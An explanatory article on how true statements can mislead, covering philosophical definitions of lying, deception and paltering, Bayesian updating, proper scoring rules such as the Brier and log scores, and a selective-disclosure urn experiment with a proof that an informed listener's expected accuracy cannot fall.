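# Misleading with true statements: selective evidence and the listener's way of updating

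## How can someone mislead without saying anything false?

Someone misleads with true statements when they say only true things but leave the listener with a less accurate picture than before. They can do this deliberately or by accident. Philosophers treat it as closely related to lying. Economists study it as a problem of disclosure, in which a speaker (the "sender") has evidence and decides which parts of it to show a listener (the "receiver"). Whether a true statement misleads depends on the listener as well as the speaker, because two people can draw different conclusions from the same statement.

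An estate agent showing a customer round a flat can mislead in several ways without saying anything false. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) uses such an agent as a running example. The agent remarks that the parquet is shining brightly, hoping the customer will conclude that it is of high quality, and doesn't mention that the previous tenant moved out because of noisy neighbours. We can add a third case, in which the agent has letters from twenty people who have lived in the building, four of them warm and the rest lukewarm or worse, and shows the customer only the warm ones.

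Showing the four letters is cherry-picking, which means choosing from a stock of true items the ones that favour a conclusion. The customer is misled because four warm letters are a poor sample of the twenty, though no single withheld letter would have mattered much. Keeping quiet about the neighbours is omission, because it leaves out one identifiable fact that would change what the listener believes. The remark about the parquet works by implicature, which is what a listener infers from a speaker's choice of words beyond their literal meaning. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) give a clearer example in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*. Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice answers that she saw him in the cafeteria, though she also saw him leave. Gröndahl and Asokan call this implicit deception because Alice relies on Bob to infer the false idea that Jim may still be there, which is not part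 of what her sentence means.

In practice the routes overlap. Alice's answer omits Jim's departure, and anyone who cherry-picks leaves something out. Distinguishing them is still useful, if only because the customer would need a different question to catch each one: how many letters the agent holds, why the last tenant left, or whether the parquet is any good.

### Lying, deceiving, misleading and paltering

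None of this is lying on the traditional definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), that definition says that to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement doesn't have to be false, so a liar can say something true by accident. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes Gris is somewhere else. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. By this definition Ibbieta lied, even though he gave the guards accurate information.

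Some writers define lying more broadly. Sissela Bok counts any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, Jörg Meibauer includes truthful statements that convey by implicature something the speaker believes is false, and Paul Ekman includes withholding information without making any statement. By Ekman's definition, the agent lied about the neighbours by saying nothing. This report doesn't need to settle which definition is right, since all sides can agree on what the customer ends up believing.

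Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. It doesn't require an untruthful statement, or any statement at all, but the listener must end up with the false belief. If the agent praises the parquet but the customer is a skilled carpenter who can judge it correctly, the agent has tried to deceive and failed.

Many philosophers, including Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul, hold that deception must be intentional. Carson uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. In Carson's terms, she has misled Paul without deceiving him. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose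 1977 paper *The intent to deceive* set out much of the vocabulary, allow for unintentional deception, so they would say she deceived him.

Paltering is deliberately misleading someone with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, which excludes passively leaving things out. In a standard example, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Saul discusses Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship", which was true because it was in the present tense, but invited people to believe that there had never been one. The agent's four letters and the remark about the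 parquet are also palters if the agent meant the customer to draw the false conclusion, but the silence about the neighbours is not, because it is only an omission.

Philosophers disagree more sharply about omission. Chisholm and Feehan recognise four effects on a listener: she acquires a false belief, keeps one, loses a true belief, or fails to gain one. A speaker may cause each effect or merely allow it, which makes eight forms of deception. These include hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone never learns of a distant earthquake, and failing to correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. James Edwin Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, replies that the person without the newspaper is merely ignorant, not deceived. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga, and keeping someone from knowing it is only keeping her in the dark. *The morality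 of deception* defends a similar position, with a large and principled break between lying or misleading and merely not revealing something, although it allows that silence can deceive in some contexts.

Carson gives the example of a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a good deal of money and does not mention it. He holds that withholding information can amount to deception when the listener clearly expects to be told, and that the adviser causes her client to believe falsely that there is nothing more to save. Mahon objects, in *Lying and Deception*, a review of Carson's book of that name in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that the client's expectation does not show that the adviser intends to deceive. That seems right about intention, but the example still shows how silence can produce a false belief rather than mere ignorance. The client takes the silence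 to mean that there is nothing more to claim, because advisers normally speak up. Similarly, a customer who assumes that estate agents volunteer every defect will take an agent's silence as a sign that the neighbours are quiet, while a customer who doesn't assume this may infer nothing from it.

Cherry-picking raises a different difficulty for the definitions, because Mahon's own account requires the deceiver to bring about the evidence on which the false belief rests. On this account, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book purporting to prove that there are vampires in England and Ben reads it and is convinced, but not if he only gets Ben to read such a book by somebody else. The agent did not write the tenants' letters either. One could answer that the agent made the bundle of four letters and that the bundle is itself evidence, but it is unclear from the definition whether a selection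 counts as new evidence.

### Beliefs as probabilities

All these definitions treat a false belief as something a listener either has or lacks. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that much communication succeeds without producing outright belief. A weather report may only make rain seem more likely. A large poker bet may raise enough doubt to make an opponent fold without convincing him that the bettor has a strong hand. Suppose that believing a claim means giving it a probability above 90%. Then a speaker who raises a listener's confidence in a falsehood from 10% to 85% causes no false belief, while one who raises it from 89% to 91% does, even though the first speaker has plainly done more damage.

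Fallis and Lewis treat a signal as misleading when it moves the receiver's probabilities further from the truth, whatever the sender intended. They leave intention out partly because some insects have evolved an appearance that misleads predators, and insects can hardly intend to mislead. In this accuracy sense, a statement is misleading if it leaves the listener's beliefs less accurate than some stated baseline. The natural baseline is what the listener believed before the statement. Measuring accuracy requires a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the truth is known.

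Probabilities also allow an exact account of how a belief ought to change. The listener's probability for a claim before she receives a message is her prior, and her probability afterwards is her posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

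posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a claim H and evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The likelihood ratio, the last bracket, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the customer thinks there is a 20% chance that the flat is damp, and then notices a musty smell in the hallway. If 60% of damp flats have that smell and 10% of dry ones do, the likelihood ratio is 6. Her odds rise from 1/4 to 6/4, and her probability from 20% to 60%.

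The two percentages apply only if she came across the smell, or its absence, in the ordinary course of looking round. They no longer apply if the agent chose which rooms she walked through, because an agent with a damp flat to let might steer her past the musty room. A tour with no musty smell would then be weaker evidence of a dry flat than it seems.

An update rule determines what a listener believes after hearing a message, given what she believed before. Bayes' rule is one example, but a listener may follow a different rule, or follow Bayes' rule while being wrong about the speaker. In a joke that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Pavel tells Trofim on a train that he is going to Pinsk, which is true. Suppose Trofim expects Pavel to lie and concludes that Pavel must be going to Minsk. The true statement has misled him, though it would have informed a more trusting passenger.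 Trofim's reasoning may be faultless given his opinion of Pavel, but he is wrong about how Pavel chooses what to say.

### The urn

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that uses an urn, where the probabilities are known, unlike those for flats and train journeys. The urn is equally likely to be red or yellow, and it holds balls marked A, B, C or D in proportions that depend on its colour.

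| Ball | Share of the red urn | Share of the yellow urn | Likelihood ratio for red, if drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 4.5 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| D | 10% | 45% | 0.22 |

The speaker draws N balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, looks at them all, and then shows the listener one. The speaker cannot forge a letter or show a ball that was never drawn, so whatever the listener sees is true. But the speaker wants the listener to believe the urn is red whether or not it is, and so shows the ball that most favours red, which is an A if there is one, otherwise a B, and so on. The listener knows the proportions in the table and starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the urn is red.

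In one draw, the three balls come out A, C and D, and the speaker shows only the A. Someone who saw all three would multiply the ratios, 4.5 × 0.8 × 0.22, and get 0.8 (the A and the D cancel exactly). From even odds, that gives a probability of about 44% for red, so the full draw is slight evidence against red.

In the version that Farina and colleagues study, the speaker also sees the colour of the urn and may show up to K balls, where K is a limit such as the column space in a newspaper. This lets them separate two ways of handling unfavourable evidence. Concealment is presenting fewer items than one could, and selection is choosing which items to present. If K is one and the speaker always shows a ball, the speaker conceals nothing in this sense and influences the listener only through selection. Knowing the colour makes no difference to a speaker who always shows the best ball, since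 that policy depends only on the letters.

A selection rule is the speaker's policy for choosing which of the available true items to present. In the laboratory, the rule might be to show the best ball, a ball picked at random, or the first ball drawn. Outside the laboratory, Farina and colleagues point to the journalist who picks news events for how they reflect on a candidate, the defence lawyer who picks evidence that might win an acquittal, and the firm that advertises only some features of its product. They also quote Walter Lippmann, who wrote in 1922 that every newspaper reaches its reader as "the result of a whole series of selections".

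A selection rule covers what the speaker would do with every possible draw, so the listener cannot infer it from the one ball she sees. An A looks the same whether the speaker picked it at random or searched fifty balls for it, and "I drew this ball" is true either way. To apply Bayes' rule, she needs to know how often the speaker would show her an A from a red urn and how often from a yellow one. If the speaker shows a ball picked at random, or the first ball drawn, the table gives both figures. If the speaker always shows the best ball, she has to calculate them from the table and N.

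## How is the accuracy of a belief measured?

Before working out how much evidence an A provides when the speaker always shows the best ball, we need a way to tell whether seeing it makes the listener's belief more or less accurate. Suppose she treats the ball as a random draw. The likelihood ratio of 4.5 then raises her probability of red from 50% to about 82%, which is closer to the truth if the urn is red and further from it if the urn is yellow. With two colours and one message, this is clear without a formula. A formula becomes useful when there are more than two possibilities, or when we have to weigh a large error in a few cases against small gains in many others.

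### The Brier score and the log score

Meteorologists have graded forecasts since 1950 with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between someone's probabilities and the truth. The truth, for this purpose, is a probability of 1 for the state that actually holds and 0 for all the others. If state i is the true one and the listener gives it probability pᵢ, then

Brier score = (1 − pᵢ)² + the sum of pⱼ² over all the false states j

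The log score uses only the probability of the true state:

log score = −ln pᵢ

The Brier score and the log score are both penalties, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. When the listener is 50% confident that the urn is red, her Brier score is 0.5 and her log score is 0.69. If her confidence rises to 82%, her Brier score falls to 0.07 and her log score to 0.20 if the urn is red, but they rise to 1.34 and 1.70 if it is yellow.

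The Brier score can never exceed 2, whereas the log score is infinite for someone who gives the truth a probability of zero. Only the Brier score depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the false states. Someone who gives the truth 40% has a Brier score of 0.54 if she splits the other 60% evenly between two falsehoods and 0.72 if she puts it all on one.

Writers scale the Brier score differently. McCutcheon notes that with two states, a "half Brier" score is more common, which counts one squared difference instead of two equal ones. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, divides the total by the number of propositions. The choice of scale doesn't affect which of two beliefs about the same question is more accurate, but a penalty of 0.25 in one paper may be 0.5 in another.

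Some work on signalling uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far a distribution p lies from another distribution t:

D(t ‖ p) = the sum over all states j of tⱼ ln(tⱼ / pⱼ)

Let t be the true distribution, with probability 1 on state i and 0 elsewhere. Every term of the divergence for a false state is then zero (by convention, 0 × ln 0 = 0). The only term left is 1 × ln(1/pᵢ), or −ln pᵢ, which is the log score. Swapping t and p would make the divergence infinite for anyone who isn't certain of the truth.

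For a listener who follows Bayes' rule, the improvement in the log score has a simple form:

improvement = ln [P(message | true state) / P(message)]

A message therefore improves her log score exactly when it was more likely in the true state than she thought it was overall.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's real probability minimises one's expected penalty, and strictly proper if nothing else one could state does equally well. In the urn case, let p be the listener's real probability for red and q the probability she states. Her Brier penalty is 2(1 − q)² if the urn is red and 2q² if it is yellow, so the penalty she expects is

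2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q² = 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term by choosing a different q. The term before it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating p. With the log score, her expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)], which is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

Plain distance, without the squaring, isn't proper. Joyce imagines a person who thinks a die is fair, and so gives a probability of 5/6 to each of the six claims that a particular face will not come up. If the penalty for each claim is the distance between that probability and the truth, the person expects a penalty of 10/36 per claim. Being certain of all six claims would reduce the expected penalty to 6/36, although the claims cannot all be true. By this measure, the person would expect a speaker who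 talked her into the contradiction to make her beliefs more accurate, so it is a poor measure of whether people have been misled.

Economists usually treat a scoring rule as an incentive, as when an employer docks a forecaster's pay for bad predictions. Joyce uses it as a standard by which a third party can grade someone's beliefs. We use it Joyce's way, because we want to grade the beliefs of people who aren't trying to minimise a Brier score, such as a customer viewing a flat.

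### Skyrms's test for misleading signals

In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a test that needs no scoring rule. Under this test, a signal is misleading if it raises the probability of any false state or lowers the probability of the true one. With two states, the test agrees with both scores, because raising the probability of the false state lowers that of the true one. Fallis and Lewis argue that the test gives wrong results when there are three or more states.

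They illustrate this with a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a passer-by turns over the third cup and finds nothing. His probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). He has correctly ruled out one cup and learned nothing that favours either of the others. But one of those cups is also empty, and its probability has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so what he saw was misleading by Skyrms's test. The same thing happens whenever someone rules out one falsehood and another remains, because the probability of the option ruled out is redistributed among the remaining options, including the false one.

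Skyrms's test also gives strange results when evidence comes in stages. Suppose the first state is true. One piece of evidence moves the listener from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and another moves her to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each step raises the probability of a false state, so each is misleading by Skyrms's test. Yet together they raise the probability of the true state and lower that of both false ones, which is an improvement by the same test. Fallis and Lewis accept that two pieces of evidence can each mislead alone and still inform together. But this normally happens because the later piece wouldn't mislead someone who already had the earlier one. In this example, the later piece is misleading by the test even though the listener already has the earlier one.

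| Listener's probabilities (true state first) | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 1.099 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 0.560 | 0.916 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.375 | 0.693 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.500 | 0.693 |

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only when it makes beliefs less accurate. By that standard, neither the empty cup nor either of the two steps is misleading, whichever score we use. They accept the awkward consequence that a predatory firefly which copies another species' mating signal does not mislead its prey once the prey have adjusted to the fraud. They also point out that Skyrms uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure distances between probability distributions. If he had used it to measure distance from the truth, he would have arrived at the log score and the simpler test that a signal misleads exactly when it lowers the probability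 of the true state.

Skyrms also used his test to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible. His example was a game in which every signal rules out a false state. If Fallis and Lewis's correction is right, none of those signals misleads anyone.

### When proper scoring rules disagree

The Brier and log scores agree on the examples in that paper, so Fallis and Lewis didn't have to choose between them. They describe cases where the scores disagree in other work. In one example from Lewis and Fallis, *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, the suspects in a murder are Tom, Dick and Harry, and Tom did it. A detective starts with probabilities of (1/7, 3/7, 3/7), then finds evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two. Her probabilities become (1/4, 3/4, 0). Her log score improves from 1.946 to 1.386, but her Brier score worsens from 1.102 to 1.125.

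Splitting the Brier score in two shows why. The part for Tom falls from 0.735 to 0.563, because she is now more confident that he is guilty. The part for the innocent suspects rises by slightly more, from 0.367 to 0.563, because her confidence in their guilt was split between Dick and Harry and is now all on Dick.

A speaker who knows that Tom is guilty but wants Dick convicted can deliberately bring this about by truthfully clearing Harry. Clearing Harry informs the detective by the log score but misleads her by the Brier score.

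According to Park's *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Fallis and Lewis argued in 2016 that examples of this kind show the Brier rule to be a bad measure of accuracy. They think ruling out a falsehood must always count as progress if the other possibilities stay in the same proportions. Suppose the detective thinks each of ten innocent suspects is three times as likely as Tom to be guilty, and she clears them one at a time. Her Brier score gets steadily worse, rising from 1.03 to 1.125, until she clears the last one and it drops to zero. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, find the same pattern in the history of science. The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 ruled out a stationary ether, but left open both an ether dragged along by the Earth and the truth, that there is no ether. If a physicist had given "no ether" 4% and the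 other two hypotheses 48% each, the result would have worsened her Brier score from 1.38 to 1.69.

Accuracy can fall even when the truth starts out fairly probable. In another of their examples, a scientist in 1999 gives 45% to the true view of autism, that it has environmental causes but the MMR vaccine isn't one of them. She gives 50% to there being no environmental causes, and 5% to the vaccine being a cause. Studies that rule out the vaccine worsen her Brier score from 0.555 to 0.562.

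One possible reply is that these people reasoned well and were unlucky. A Bayesian can expect to become more accurate on average and still become less accurate on a particular occasion. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that the evidence was misleading in the accuracy sense, which Lewis and Fallis deny. They compare the detective with someone who tosses a fair coin five times and gets five heads. Those tosses favour a false hypothesis (that the coin is biased) over the true one, but clearing Harry doesn't favour Dick over Tom.

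Joyce, who defends the Brier score, suggested to Lewis and Fallis that the listener's prior "aims" the change in belief, so someone who starts badly wrong may move further from the truth even on good evidence. Richard Pettigrew, another defender, has argued on separate grounds for starting with equal probabilities, and from that start, ruling out a false hypothesis always improves the Brier score. Lewis and Fallis answer Joyce that evidence that isn't misleading shouldn't mislead anyone, whatever their prior. They add that starting with equal probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because one early piece of misleading evidence could lead the listener to consider the truth less likely than its rivals.

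Dunn gives a more direct defence in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*. He holds that the detective's new belief really is less accurate, because her false confidence is now concentrated on one man. Lewis and Fallis agree that concentration can make a belief worse, as it would if she moved to (1/7, 6/7, 0), but they think her greater confidence in Tom's guilt outweighs it here. Park questions their use of the ratio of new to old probability to measure the effect of evidence. He shows that the Brier score satisfies a different version of the principle that evidence favouring the truth should improve a belief.

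Joyce also made a positive case for the Brier score in 2009, before this objection appeared. If we extend the score to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another, the distance is the same in both directions, which isn't true of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The score also splits into two parts that seem worth measuring. One is calibration, or whether things the forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and the other is how well her probabilities separate truths from falsehoods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, two sets of conditions that philosophers published in 2010 single out the Brier score. Later conditions, from Williams and Pettigrew, allow a family of strictly proper rules. Joyce himself says the Brier score isn't right for every purpose.

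The disagreement may come partly from wanting one measure to suit every use of a belief. Levinstein describes a proper score as the loss a person should expect from acting on a belief, averaged over the decisions she might face. For a yes-or-no claim, the Brier score gives equal weight to every level of confidence at which someone might act, while the log score gives more weight to levels near 0% and 100%. If a jury will convict anyone it thinks at least 70% likely to be guilty, clearing Harry gets an innocent man convicted. If the detective plans to keep investigating until one suspect is left, clearing Harry brings her closer to Tom. The same true statement seems to have harmed the jury's belief and helped the detective's, although they hold the same probabilities.

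### Which question are the beliefs about?

So far we have scored the detective on who committed the murder. We could also score her on narrower questions.

| Question | Brier score before and after clearing Harry | Log score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | 1.102 → 1.125 | 1.946 → 1.386 |
| Did Tom do it? | 1.469 → 1.125 | 1.946 → 1.386 |
| Did Dick do it? | 0.367 → 1.125 | 0.560 → 1.386 |
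| Did Harry do it? | 0.367 → 0 | 0.560 → 0 |

Both scores improve on the question of whether Tom did it but get much worse on whether Dick did it. Similarly, the estate agent's four warm letters may give the customer a more accurate idea of what those four tenants think but a less accurate idea of the building. An agent accused of misleading her can always find some question on which she is now better informed.

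Propriety doesn't tell us which question to use. Lewis and Fallis construct a version of the Brier score in which the claim that squirrels eat nuts has a weight of 1 and every other claim has a weight of one millionth. It is strictly proper but useless for measuring accuracy about anything except whether squirrels eat nuts. The log score doesn't always avoid the problem with eliminations either. If we treat each suspect's guilt as a separate yes-or-no question and add up the log scores, clearing Harry can make the total worse. For example, if the detective starts at (1/13, 6/13, 6/13), the total rises from 3.80 to 3.89.

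Choosing carefully which questions to score can sometimes settle a dispute about accuracy. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis showed that hand-washing prevented childbed fever. He blamed particles from corpses, but the real cause was microbes. Lewis and colleagues suppose that a typical doctor of the time gave 80% to a cause that was neither microbial nor carried on hands, and that Semmelweis's evidence left her nearly certain of a non-microbial cause carried on hands. If we score her on the four combinations of hands and microbes, her Brier score worsens from 1.672 to 1.960, even though she is now right about hands. If we instead give the weight to the two underlying questions, whether hands carry the disease and whether microbes cause it, as Dunn and Schoenfield (2022) propose, her score improves from 3.264 to 1.960. The method works less well when two falsehoods are equally close to the truth,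 as Lewis and colleagues argue of the wave and particle theories of light.

### Compared with what?

Whether a statement made someone's beliefs less accurate also depends on what we compare them with. Suppose the urn is yellow, and the speaker draws a C and two Ds but shows only the C, the ball that most favors red. The listener again treats it as if the speaker had picked it at random. We can compare her belief with what she would have believed after seeing no balls, one picked at random from the three, or all three.

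| What the listener sees | Her probability for red | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.500 |
| The C that the speaker chose | 44% | 0.395 |
| One of the three, picked at random | 44% or 18% | 0.176 on average |
| All three | 4% | 0.003 |

The speaker has left the listener with a more accurate belief than silence would have, but a less accurate one than a random ball or full disclosure would have.

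Weather forecasters face the same choice when they use a skill score, which compares a forecast's score with that of a baseline forecast. Tippett (2008), in *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”*, gives the example of climatology, the long-run record of the weather. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score*, ask which baseline is best. The usual formula is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's score to the baseline's, so a positive result means that the forecast beat the baseline. By this formula, the speaker's C gets +0.21 against silence and −1.25 against a random ball.

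The silence baseline shows whether the listener would have been better off hearing nothing. It should mean the belief she held beforehand, because actual silence can itself convey information, as it did to the tax adviser's client. Comparison with a random ball isolates the effect of selection, since she sees one ball either way. Full disclosure is a stricter baseline, and using it would blur the distinction most philosophers draw between misleading someone and keeping her in the dark. It also doesn't always produce the most accurate belief. If the A, C and D of the earlier example came from a red urn, the listener is closer to the truth after seeing only the A than after seeing all three.

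Skyrms uses another baseline to decide whether a deceived listener has lost anything. He compares the listener's payoff with what it would have been if the listener had known the true state for certain. In a game that Fallis and Lewis discuss, males of an imaginary species choose where to mate after a signal from the female. Land is best for the male if she is terrestrial, and water is best if she is amphibious or purely aquatic. An amphibious female prefers the beach, so she sends a signal that shows only that she isn't purely aquatic. The male takes her to the beach and gets a payoff of 8. Without the signal he would have chosen water, his best guess at the start, and got 10. The signal has therefore made his belief more accurate but lowered his payoff. Averaged over all three types of female, though, the signals raise his payoff from 6.7 to 8.7.

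### One message or an average?

We can measure accuracy after one message in one state, averaged over all the messages a speaker might send in that state, or averaged over all the states as well. Suppose a customer is 80% sure that a flat is dry and hires a surveyor, whose reports are either green or amber. The surveyor gives a green report for 9 out of 16 dry flats and 4 out of 16 damp ones. A green report raises the customer's confidence that the flat is dry to 90%, and an amber one lowers it to 70%. The penalties below are for her belief before and after the report.

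| What we score | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| An amber report on a dry flat | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.223 → 0.357 |
| Average report on a dry flat | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.223 → 0.215 |
| Average report on a damp flat | 1.28 → 1.14 | 1.609 → 1.479 |
| Average over all flats | 0.32 → 0.30 | 0.500 → 0.468 |

The amber report on a dry flat makes her less accurate on both scores. When we average over the reports a dry flat might get, the Brier score still gets worse but the log score improves, so the two can change in opposite directions even when there are only two states. When we also average over dry and damp flats, both improve, as they must for a Bayesian listener whose probabilities are correct.

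Philosophers disagree about which level matters. *Signals* and the work that followed it usually assess one signal in one state. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, a forum post about a 2019 paper by Manolo Martínez, reports his complaint that this ignores the code the signal belongs to. The post still allows that a single signal can be deceptive. Both approaches are useful. A customer who turned down a dry flat because of an amber report has reason to complain about that report, while someone deciding whether to hire the surveyor should care about the average across the surveyor's reports.

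An average over all states also depends on how common each state is. The last row of the table assumes that 80% of such flats are dry, as the customer believes. If more than about 93% are dry and she still starts from 80%, the surveyor's reports make her average Brier score worse.

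## Can selected evidence mislead a listener who knows how it was selected?

Selected evidence can mislead an informed listener on a particular occasion, but not on average. An informed listener follows Bayes' rule, starts with the right prior and knows the speaker's selection rule. The surveyor's customer was an informed listener as long as 80% of such flats really were dry, and the reports improved her average score. The surveyor wasn't trying to deceive her. The speaker with the urn does pick a ball to make the listener believe in red, but even then an informed listener's average accuracy can't fall.

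### How much evidence is the best ball?

Suppose the speaker draws ten balls and always shows the best one. When the listener sees an A, she needs to know how often the speaker would show her one from each urn. The chance that none of the ten balls is an A is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.3%, for the red urn and 0.90¹⁰, or about 35%, for the yellow one. She would therefore see an A 99.7% of the time if the urn is red and 65.1% of the time if it is yellow. The likelihood ratio is 1.53, compared with 4.5 for a random draw, so her probability of red rises from 50% to only 60.5%.

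Being shown a B is much stronger evidence. The speaker shows a B only if the ten balls include no A and at least one B, which happens 0.25% of the time with a red urn and 32% of the time with a yellow one. The listener's probability of red drops to about 0.8%, although a single B drawn at random would have raised it to 56%.

We use the half Brier score here and call it the squared error. The listener starts with a squared error of 0.250, whichever colour the urn is. The table gives her average squared error after she sees the best of N balls.

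| Balls drawn (N) | Probability of red after an A | Probability of red after a B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8% | 55.6% | 0.193 |
| 4 | 72.5% | 16.7% | 0.163 |
| 10 | 60.5% | 0.8% | 0.198 |
| 50 | 50.1% | almost 0 | 0.249 |

The listener does better when the speaker picks the best of four balls than when the speaker has only one ball to show. Farina and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. As the number of balls grows, speakers with a yellow urn find an A more often, so an A is weaker evidence of red. But a speaker who can't find an A is also more likely to have a yellow urn, so the lower letters become stronger evidence of yellow. With four balls, the second effect is larger. With fifty, speakers can show an A from 99.5% of yellow urns, and the listener learns almost nothing.

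Selection can help even more when the speaker shows three balls. Farina and colleagues measure informativeness by the correlation between the urn's colour and the listener's guess. They predict a correlation of 0.70 if the speaker draws three balls and shows them all, 0.85 if the speaker shows the best three of ten, and 0.24 if the speaker shows the best three of fifty.

### Why expected accuracy can't fall

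The average improves in every row of the table, and it would do so whatever the urns contained. Let π(i) be the listener's prior probability for state i, and let S(q, i) be the penalty for holding probabilities q when the state is i. The selection rule and the odds of each draw determine P(m | i), the probability that she receives message m in state i. After message m, she updates by Bayes' rule to the probabilities pₘ.

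Because the listener's prior and her understanding of the selection rule are both correct, state i holds in a fraction pₘ(i) of the cases where she receives m.

Second, the scoring rule is proper, so for someone whose real probabilities are pₘ, no other probabilities have a lower expected penalty. That includes the ones she started with:

the sum over i of pₘ(i) S(pₘ, i) ≤ the sum over i of pₘ(i) S(π, i)

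Third, we multiply both sides by P(m), the overall probability of the message, and add up over all messages. The left side becomes her average penalty after hearing the speaker. On the right, P(m) pₘ(i) adds up over the messages to π(i), because some message is produced whenever state i holds. The right side is therefore the sum over i of π(i) S(π, i), which is her average penalty beforehand. So her average penalty can't rise. If the rule is strictly proper, her average penalty falls whenever some possible message would change her probabilities.

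The proof requires only that the selection rule give each message a probability in each state, so the result holds even if the speaker knows the truth and wants the listener to be as wrong as possible. The listener could always ignore the message and keep her old belief, and because the scoring rule is proper, using the message is at least as good on average.

For squared error, the gain is the average squared difference between her new probability and her old one. With ten balls, about three-quarters of the gain comes from the 16% of cases where she sees a B.

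The accuracy theorem belongs to an older tradition about the value of information. The best-known version, described in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), is I. J. Good's 1967 proof that someone who maximises expected utility always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. According to *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024), Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931, and Frank Ramsey knew of it but never published it. Graham Oddie gave a version about accuracy in 1997, which Wayne Myrvold and others have since generalised. The accuracy version follows from Good's theorem if we treat the listener's choice of a probability as the decision and the penalty as lost utility.

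### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on four assumptions about the listener and the average.

- Her prior is right, meaning that it matches how often each state occurs.
- She knows the selection rule and how much evidence the speaker had to choose from. She doesn't need the exact number of balls if she has the right probabilities for it. But if she thinks the speaker drew ten when it was always fifty, her average squared error is 0.260, which is worse than hearing nothing.
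- She conditions on the right fact, which is that the speaker *showed* her this ball. If she sees a B and conditions only on the fact that the ten balls include a B, she arrives at 51% for red instead of 0.8%.
- We take the average over the true distribution of states and messages. If we used her own probabilities and they were wrong, we would learn only that she expects to become more accurate.

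Good's proof also requires the possible pieces of evidence to divide up the possibilities without overlapping, so that she can always tell which piece she has. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that evidence about the outside world often fails this condition. In his first example, someone about to look at a wall is 99% confident that it is red and 1% confident that it is white under a red light, which would make it look red. Suppose her evidence in either case is that the wall is red. If she conditions on that, she becomes certain that the wall is red, whatever its actual colour. She therefore knows before looking that her confidence will go up, and her expected squared error rises slightly, from 0.0099 to 0.0100.

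Looking can also lead her to a worse decision. In Das's example, she chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and a certain payment of 0.995. At 99% confidence she should take the certain payment, but after looking she will take the bet. So she should choose before looking if she can.

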